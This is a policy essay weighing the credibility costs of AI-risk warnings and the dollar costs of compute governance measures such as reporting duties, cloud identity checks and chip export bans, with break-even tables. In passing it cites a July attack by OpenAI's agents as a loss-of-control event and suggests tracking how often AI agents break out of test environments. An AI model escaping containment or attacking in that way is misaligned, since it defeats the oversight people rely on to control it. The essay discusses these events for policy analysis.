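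OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it was worried about spam and propaganda, not catastrophe, so the case is a poor example of a failed prophecy. But journalists presented the decision as a claim that the program was "too dangerous to release", and critics still bring it up. Advocates can lose credibility this way for predictions they didn't make.

Compute thresholds can also damage advocates' credibility. In 2023 a think tank, The Future Society, proposed strict duties for general-purpose models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, including outside audits and a commitment to pause or withdraw models that developers could not show to be trustworthy. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download, fell within that range at about 8×10^23 FLOP. When models above a threshold turn out to be harmless, critics can easily treat the threshold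 as a failed prediction, even though it never implied that every such model would cause a disaster.

By 2026, critics were regularly citing earlier warnings as a reason to doubt new ones. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in the AI industry have been wrong, and that working there makes those people less reliable. Jones (2026) accuses the industry in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* of using frightening predictions to advertise its products, and says that none of the dangers it warned of in the past have come to pass.

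Some of the warnings Jones mocks cover periods that have not ended. For example, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years. It is too early in October 2026 to call that estimate wrong, and even if it is right, the ten years will most likely pass without AI killing everyone.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, fears that premature warnings will leave people unprepared when AI as capable as humans does arrive. He also thinks the warnings have made AI companies more powerful by exaggerating what their products can do.

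The public has so far shown little sign of no longer listening to warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026 and warned that AI could wipe out humanity, drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A similar message from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Views measure attention rather than belief, but people tired of such warnings would probably have ignored this one.

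Advocates have worried about crying wolf since at least 2023, when AI warnings first received wide political attention. One imagined that by 2028 the warnings would look silly just as the risk was becoming serious, and that the politicians who had supported them would be embarrassed. Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would think the concern had been foolish.

Events in 2026 mostly support the second view. Jones includes loss of control among the fears that have not come true, which is hard to reconcile with the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Critics can no longer say that nothing has happened, but they can still call extinction far-fetched. Marcus (2026) made that argument in September in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, while insisting that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks.

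If no crisis follows, people may remember the warnings as exaggerated rather than invented. That would help advocates only a little, because the swine flu campaign also began with a real outbreak and a real death, and it still lost credibility.

### Does calling it insurance help?

An advocate who says the danger will come has no defence if it doesn't, and loses much more credibility than one who says there is a 10 per cent chance of it in the next decade and that the precaution is worth taking.

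If critics put the chance of a crisis at 1 per cent over the decade, ten years without a crisis should lower the initially undecided voter's confidence in the advocates only from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent. If the advocates had said 10 per cent a year and the critics 1 per cent a year, it should fall to about 28 per cent. Using the word "insurance" does not change either result.

Advocates have to state the probability of the danger publicly before the outcome is known. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a swine flu pandemic. As *Reflections* points out, this left Ford with a possibility of "unknown" probability and no reason to reconsider as the months passed without another outbreak.

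*Reflections* suggests asking experts who won't give a number what evidence would change their minds, and what they would do then. It also suggests that the government could have made the vaccine and then waited for a second outbreak before using it. Leading sceptics in the states said they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months. Winter and Bullock propose similar AI rules, which would take effect only after a specified event.

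A decade without a disaster can't show that a 10 per cent forecast of one was wrong, so advocates could keep defending the forecast indefinitely. They would be easier to hold to account if they also published forecasts for the next year or two, such as how often AI agents will break out of test environments, and reported the results.

The damage to advocates' credibility also depends on how much the policy cost. Few people will feel cheated if a reporting rule that costs at most about $12 million a year proves unnecessary. But a supplier that lost its Chinese customers and laid off staff because of export controls is unlikely to be satisfied with the explanation that the controls were insurance.

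Some advocates object that politicians don't act on careful probabilities. They may be right, since David Sencer's forceful 1976 memo on swine flu led to a national vaccination programme within weeks. But advocates shouldn't need to exaggerate the danger to justify a cheap measure. If they got an expensive one passed only by exaggerating, the public would have good reason to trust them less afterwards.

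### The cost of opposing a measure that was needed

People who oppose a precaution also risk their credibility. In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, opposed tighter regulation of derivatives, financial contracts that later helped spread the 2008 crisis. In October 2008, when the crisis had already damaged the economy, he told Congress that he had found a flaw in his thinking about how markets work. His reputation never fully recovered.

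A crisis would damage the credibility of opponents of AI rules much more than a quiet decade would damage that of careful advocates. If advocates had put the chance of a crisis at 10 per cent and opponents at 1 per cent, a crisis would raise an undecided voter's confidence in the advocates from 50 to about 91 per cent. Opponents who had called the danger a fantasy would lose even more credibility. Those who had accepted that the danger was possible, but shown that a particular measure cost too much for the protection it offered, would have a better defence.

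Quiggin thinks this imbalance explains much of the spending before 2000. A manager who argued for fixing computers only when they failed would have been thanked little for saving money, but blamed heavily, and perhaps sued, if something important had broken. A manager who overspent could say the repairs had worked. Quiggin writes that the sceptics got "vindication, but no credit".

Officials who advise on AI could face the same temptation to support precautions they privately doubt. Quiggin would appoint an official to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once argued against candidates for sainthood. That official could question an expensive compute rule without risking their career.

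## Adding up the premium

If no crisis occurs, compute governance measures would cost from a few million dollars a year for the cheapest to billions for the most expensive. The table gives each measure's gross premium, before any co-benefits, alongside the costs that can't be reliably priced.

| Measure | Annual cost | Costs without a price | Who pays | How easy to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP | $0.3 million to $12.2 million | Theft of reports; smaller training runs to avoid the duty; a possible rise in needless rules | A few large developers and cloud providers | Easy for an executive order; state laws need repeal |
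| Identity checks on all foreign cloud customers | $0.3 million to $172 million, or up to $414 million with engineering | Privacy, including Americans'; warrantless access; lost customers | Cloud providers, especially small ones, and their customers | The Commerce Department can withdraw the rule, but not refund the set-up costs |
| Identity checks on the largest buyers only | About $2.25 million | Privacy of perhaps 10,000 people; a threshold that may fall | Cloud providers and large AI developers | Easy, with little to dismantle |
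| Location verification | About $51 million, from invented figures | Distrust of American chips | Chipmakers, data-centre owners abroad and taxpayers | Hard once Congress has passed it |
| Country tiers | No reliable estimate | Delays, resentment, money spent on worse chips | Buyers in lower tiers and some American cloud companies | Ended within four months, but doubts about supply remained |
| Bans on chip sales to China | $4.8 billion to $7 billion if most chips find other buyers; $24 billion to $35 billion if none do | Stronger Chinese rivals; Chinese buyers' losses | Chipmakers, their suppliers and Chinese buyers | Easy on paper, but controls have lasted four years and customers may not return |

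Adding these figures would be misleading, partly because the two kinds of identity check are largely alternatives to each other. The estimates also differ in kind: the reporting estimate counts hours of staff time, the location estimate depends on assumptions, and the chip estimate measures lost profit. The chip figures include sales that Beijing would have blocked anyway, and most of what remains is probably a cost of rivalry with China.

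The ranking of measures by cost is more reliable than the amounts. If chip bans count as a safety measure at all, the lowest estimate of their cost is more than ten times the highest estimate here for identity checks.

Companies would stop paying for a reporting duty almost as soon as a government repealed it, but repeal wouldn't recover the money a web host had spent on an identity system or bring back Chinese developers who had switched to Huawei's chips.

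### Beside what the industry spends

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the total two years ago (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. But the total leaves out every other company that builds AI data centres.

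The four companies spend $730 billion a year, or about $2 billion a day. The highest cost estimate for reporting duties equals nine minutes of that spending, location verification 37 minutes, and identity checks on all foreign customers about two hours. A chip ban that cost $7 billion would equal three and a half days. In October, Microsoft alone cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because some capacity would arrive late.

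This shows that the industry could afford most of the measures, but not that they are worth the cost. The costs also often fall on people who don't have that money. A small web host gets no share of the $730 billion, and a chip ban might even help the four giants by freeing up chips that Chinese companies would have bought.

### Benefits that need no crisis

Supporters hope for three main side benefits: less cybercrime, better enforcement of sanctions and export controls, and better-informed officials. None of them has a reliable dollar figure.

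The Commerce Department said in its Federal Register notice (2024) that it couldn't put a dollar value on the benefits of its cloud proposal, partly because attackers often hide their activity.

The FBI received reports of more than $16 billion in internet-crime losses in 2024. Identity checks would have to reduce those losses by about 1 per cent to cover the upper estimate of their cost, or by about 2.3 per cent to also cover the $200 million privacy loss in the earlier example. Those reductions may be hard to achieve, because much of the money was lost to fake investments and similar scams, which depend more on persuading the victim than on renting a server.

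The think tank ITIF also doubts that the checks would stop serious attackers. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) cite Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts to stay inside some American networks for at least five years. ITIF warns that checking documents could also take staff away from real security work, in which case the co-benefit might be negative.

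Volt Typhoon is a poor guide to ordinary criminals, though. A fraudster with little skill or money might give up when a provider asks for a passport. Both effects are plausible, and a trial at a few providers would be more informative than further argument.

The results of better enforcement are easier to count than to value in money. Inspectors can report how many chips are missing, and a provider can report how many sanctioned customers it found. But the missing chips can't be valued as a loss to the seller, because the smugglers paid for them. The value of keeping a chip out of China depends on what its user there would have done with it. If an analyst attributes the cost of tracking chips to rivalry with China, the analyst should attribute this benefit to that rivalry too.

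The value of better-informed officials is easy to count twice. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies would learn from early reporting how to handle sensitive information securely and interpret it well. Most of that learning is preparation for an emergency, and the break-even formula already includes its value in the loss averted. Only the improvement in everyday decisions, such as defence planning, counts as a co-benefit.

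Even at the highest estimate of their cost, reporting duties would pay for themselves if they made a needless rule costing $1 billion a year just 1.2 percentage points less likely. But they might also make such a rule more likely, for the reasons critics give.

### How likely would a crisis have to be?

The next table applies the break-even formula to each measure. It leaves out all co-benefits because none has a reliable figure, so the measures look somewhat worse than they are.

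The second column assumes that a crisis would cost $1 trillion and that the measure would avert 1 per cent of the loss, or $10 billion. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The other columns vary the two assumptions.

| Annual cost | 1% of $1 trillion averted | 0.1% of $1 trillion averted | 1% of $10 trillion averted |
|---|---|---|---|
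| $2.25 million (checks on the largest buyers) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $12.2 million (reporting, highest estimate) | 0.12% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| $51 million (location verification) | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.05% |
| $172 million (checks on all foreign customers, upper estimate) | 1.7% | 17% | 0.17% |
| $7 billion (chip ban, most chips redirected) | 70% | Never | 7% |
| $10 billion (for comparison) | 100% | Never | 10% |
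| $35 billion (chip ban, no chips redirected) | Never | Never | 35% |

The percentages are yearly chances of a crisis. "Never" means the measure would cost more than it saved even if a crisis were certain.

A chance of 1.7 per cent a year is about 16 per cent over a decade. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent a year should reject the broad identity checks at $172 million but accept them at $68 million, the earlier estimate for 300 providers, if lost privacy and lost customers don't add too much to that figure.

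The weakest assumption is that every measure prevents the same share of the loss. A report prevents nothing unless an official reads it and can act on it. A chip ban might prevent much more than 1 per cent if the danger came from a Chinese laboratory, but almost nothing if it came from an American one.

For someone who puts the chance of a $1 trillion crisis at 1 per cent a year, the second column also gives the share of the loss that each measure would have to avert to justify its cost. Reporting duties would have to avert 0.12 per cent, and a $7 billion chip ban would have to avert 70 per cent.

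### A 95 per cent chance of waste

Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparing to regulate AI. They see a real possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the other 5 per cent would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

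The basic point is sound for information-gathering. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of working breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost. At those odds, and using the highest cost estimate, a year of reporting duties breaks even if success is worth $244 million, which is small compared with the cost of any serious crisis.

"A thousand times over" is a much stronger claim, because success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $244 billion for that year of reporting. For a $10 billion chip ban, it would have to be worth $200 trillion, more than six times what the United States produces in a year.

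Without some limit, the argument would justify almost anything, because a 5 per cent chance of a large enough benefit is always worth taking. Winter and Bullock limit it by ignoring only a measure's financial cost, not its effect on innovation, and by asking for measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. This rules out much of what makes compute governance expensive. Their argument supports reporting, whistleblower protection, testing and hiring experts, but gives little support to a chip ban or to identity checks that drive customers away.

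The argument also doesn't account for competition for the same money. If reporting, laboratory security and hiring could each use all of an agency's $100 million, a test that all three pass can't help the agency choose among them. Political effort is even scarcer than money, so devoting an "almost unlimited" amount of it to AI would mean neglecting other problems.

Some scholars think a tiny chance of infinite harm justifies strict regulation of AI. Winter and Bullock see a similar flaw in this argument, since AI's benefits might be just as large. Their objection also applies to their own measures if those slow AI down even slightly.

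Bullock (2026) restated the case in July in a form that is much easier to defend, dropping the call for almost unlimited spending and listing light-touch information-gathering first.

### An economist's budget for AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to calculate a sensible budget. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. They care only about their own lives, not about future generations. The main case makes four assumptions:

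- The risk is 1 per cent if people spend nothing.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

After allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting, remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Eliminating the half a percentage point of risk that can be removed is therefore worth 0.6 years of income. The best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for a decade, which reduces the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

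These inputs are very uncertain, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of national income. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. One per cent of American national income is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Even the $35 billion chip ban would cost only about a ninth of that.

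Jones's model shows how much to spend if spending reduces risk at the assumed rate. It contains no evidence that chip bans or identity checks reduce risk at that rate, so it doesn't show that a chip ban is worth its cost. Jones also assumes that AI will be developed regardless, so the model leaves out what people would lose if a measure delayed useful AI.

In the model, the best budget is zero if the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. That benefit is roughly the product of three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's income would eliminate (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of removing that risk in years of income (0.6). The result is $3, but it would fall below $1 if the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if spending were only a fifth as effective.

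The same calculation can test the 95 per cent argument. Suppose the money has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 per cent chance of working as well as Jones assumes. The first dollar then brings only 15 cents of benefit. It would bring 75 cents if the risk were 5 per cent, and $1.50 if the risk were 10 per cent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

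On these assumptions, a 95 per cent chance of waste is acceptable only to people who think the danger is fairly high, and the return is far below a thousandfold. Winter and Bullock could answer that a good reporting rule reduces risk far more per dollar than Jones assumes, and that helping AI go well has benefits beyond preventing deaths. Both answers are reasonable, but the first needs evidence about the particular rule, however high the stakes are.

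### How large are the hidden costs?

Industry and free-market critics argue that the official cost of a small rule leaves out its largest effects, such as customers who go abroad and products that nobody launches. ITIF concludes that the cloud proposal's trade-off "does not make sense".

Hidden costs can be large. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January 2026 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock also works, gives the example of environmental impact statements, which US agencies must prepare before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. A 2014 government report found that the average statement took 1,675 days, over four and a half years, and cost between $250,000 and $2 million. If preparing a statement delays a power line by even one year, the delay could easily cost more than the statement itself. The paper also cites estimates that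 quality rules add 23 per cent to the cost of concrete and 41 per cent to the cost of steel in nuclear plants.

These rules are expensive because they make people wait for a decision or change what they build, and export licences can do the same. Reporting duties don't make developers do either, so their hidden costs are probably much smaller.

The break-even figures show how large those costs would have to be to change the decision. Suppose someone puts the chance of a $1 trillion crisis at 1 per cent a year and expects reporting to avert 1 per cent of the loss. Reporting is then worth $100 million a year. At the highest paperwork estimate, hidden costs would have to exceed about $88 million a year, or seven times the paperwork cost, for reporting to cost more than it is worth. A 5-point rise in the chance of a needless $1 billion rule would add $50 million. Critics would need to identify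 another $38 million in hidden costs, which is possible but far from obvious.

The case against checking every foreign cloud customer is much stronger. The upper estimate for staff time alone is more than $100 million, not counting the loss of customers and privacy. ITIF also doubts that reports from cloud providers would be as useful as reports from banks, because a bank can see its customers' transactions but a cloud provider generally can't see what its customers are doing.

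ITIF also expects trade friction. France already has a security label for cloud services that effectively excludes American companies, partly because of fears about US government access to data. More reporting to Washington could encourage similar rules elsewhere. ITIF gives no figure for this cost, and its forecast of cloud losses after the Snowden revelations was inaccurate.

### If AI does the paperwork

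Compliance may get cheaper as AI takes over more of the work. The Institute for Law & AI paper was written by two people who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. They expect AI agents to test models, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and keep track of changes in the law. They don't expect the agents to provide physical security at a data centre, replace tests that need human participants, or shorten a waiting period set by law.

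Automation would therefore reduce some premiums much more than others. In the upper estimate for broad identity checks, checking customers and updating the written programmes account for $144 million of the $172 million total. If AI did nine-tenths of that work at almost no cost, the total would fall to about $42 million, which would lower the break-even probability from 1.7 to 0.4 per cent and could benefit small providers most.

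A chip ban would cost as much as before, because its cost comes from lost sales rather than from work that AI could do more cheaply. The loss of privacy wouldn't shrink either, and it might grow, because governments would have less reason to limit checks to the largest customers if the checks were cheap.

The paper proposes "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. One example is a law requiring permission to export AI models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Companies would have no duties under the law until one month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 per cent each, and it would have to be available to every affected company for at most $10,000 per model.

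The paper acknowledges that the law could start too late. A model might become able to help engineer a pathogen before anyone has built a reliable automated test for that ability.

Whether to wait depends on the price today and the value of the protection in the meantime. Suppose broad identity checks cost $172 million a year now, and the annual cost will fall to $42 million in two years. Waiting two years saves $344 million. If the checks would prevent $10 billion in damage in a crisis, someone who puts the chance of a crisis at 1 per cent a year should wait, because the lost protection is worth $200 million to them. Someone who puts the chance at 3 per cent should not wait, because the lost protection is worth $600 million.

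Delaying reporting duties by two years would save companies at most about $24 million. Winter and Bullock point out that agencies need years to recruit experts and set up secure ways of handling information. If agencies didn't begin until compliance was nearly free, the government might not be ready to use the reports when it needed them.
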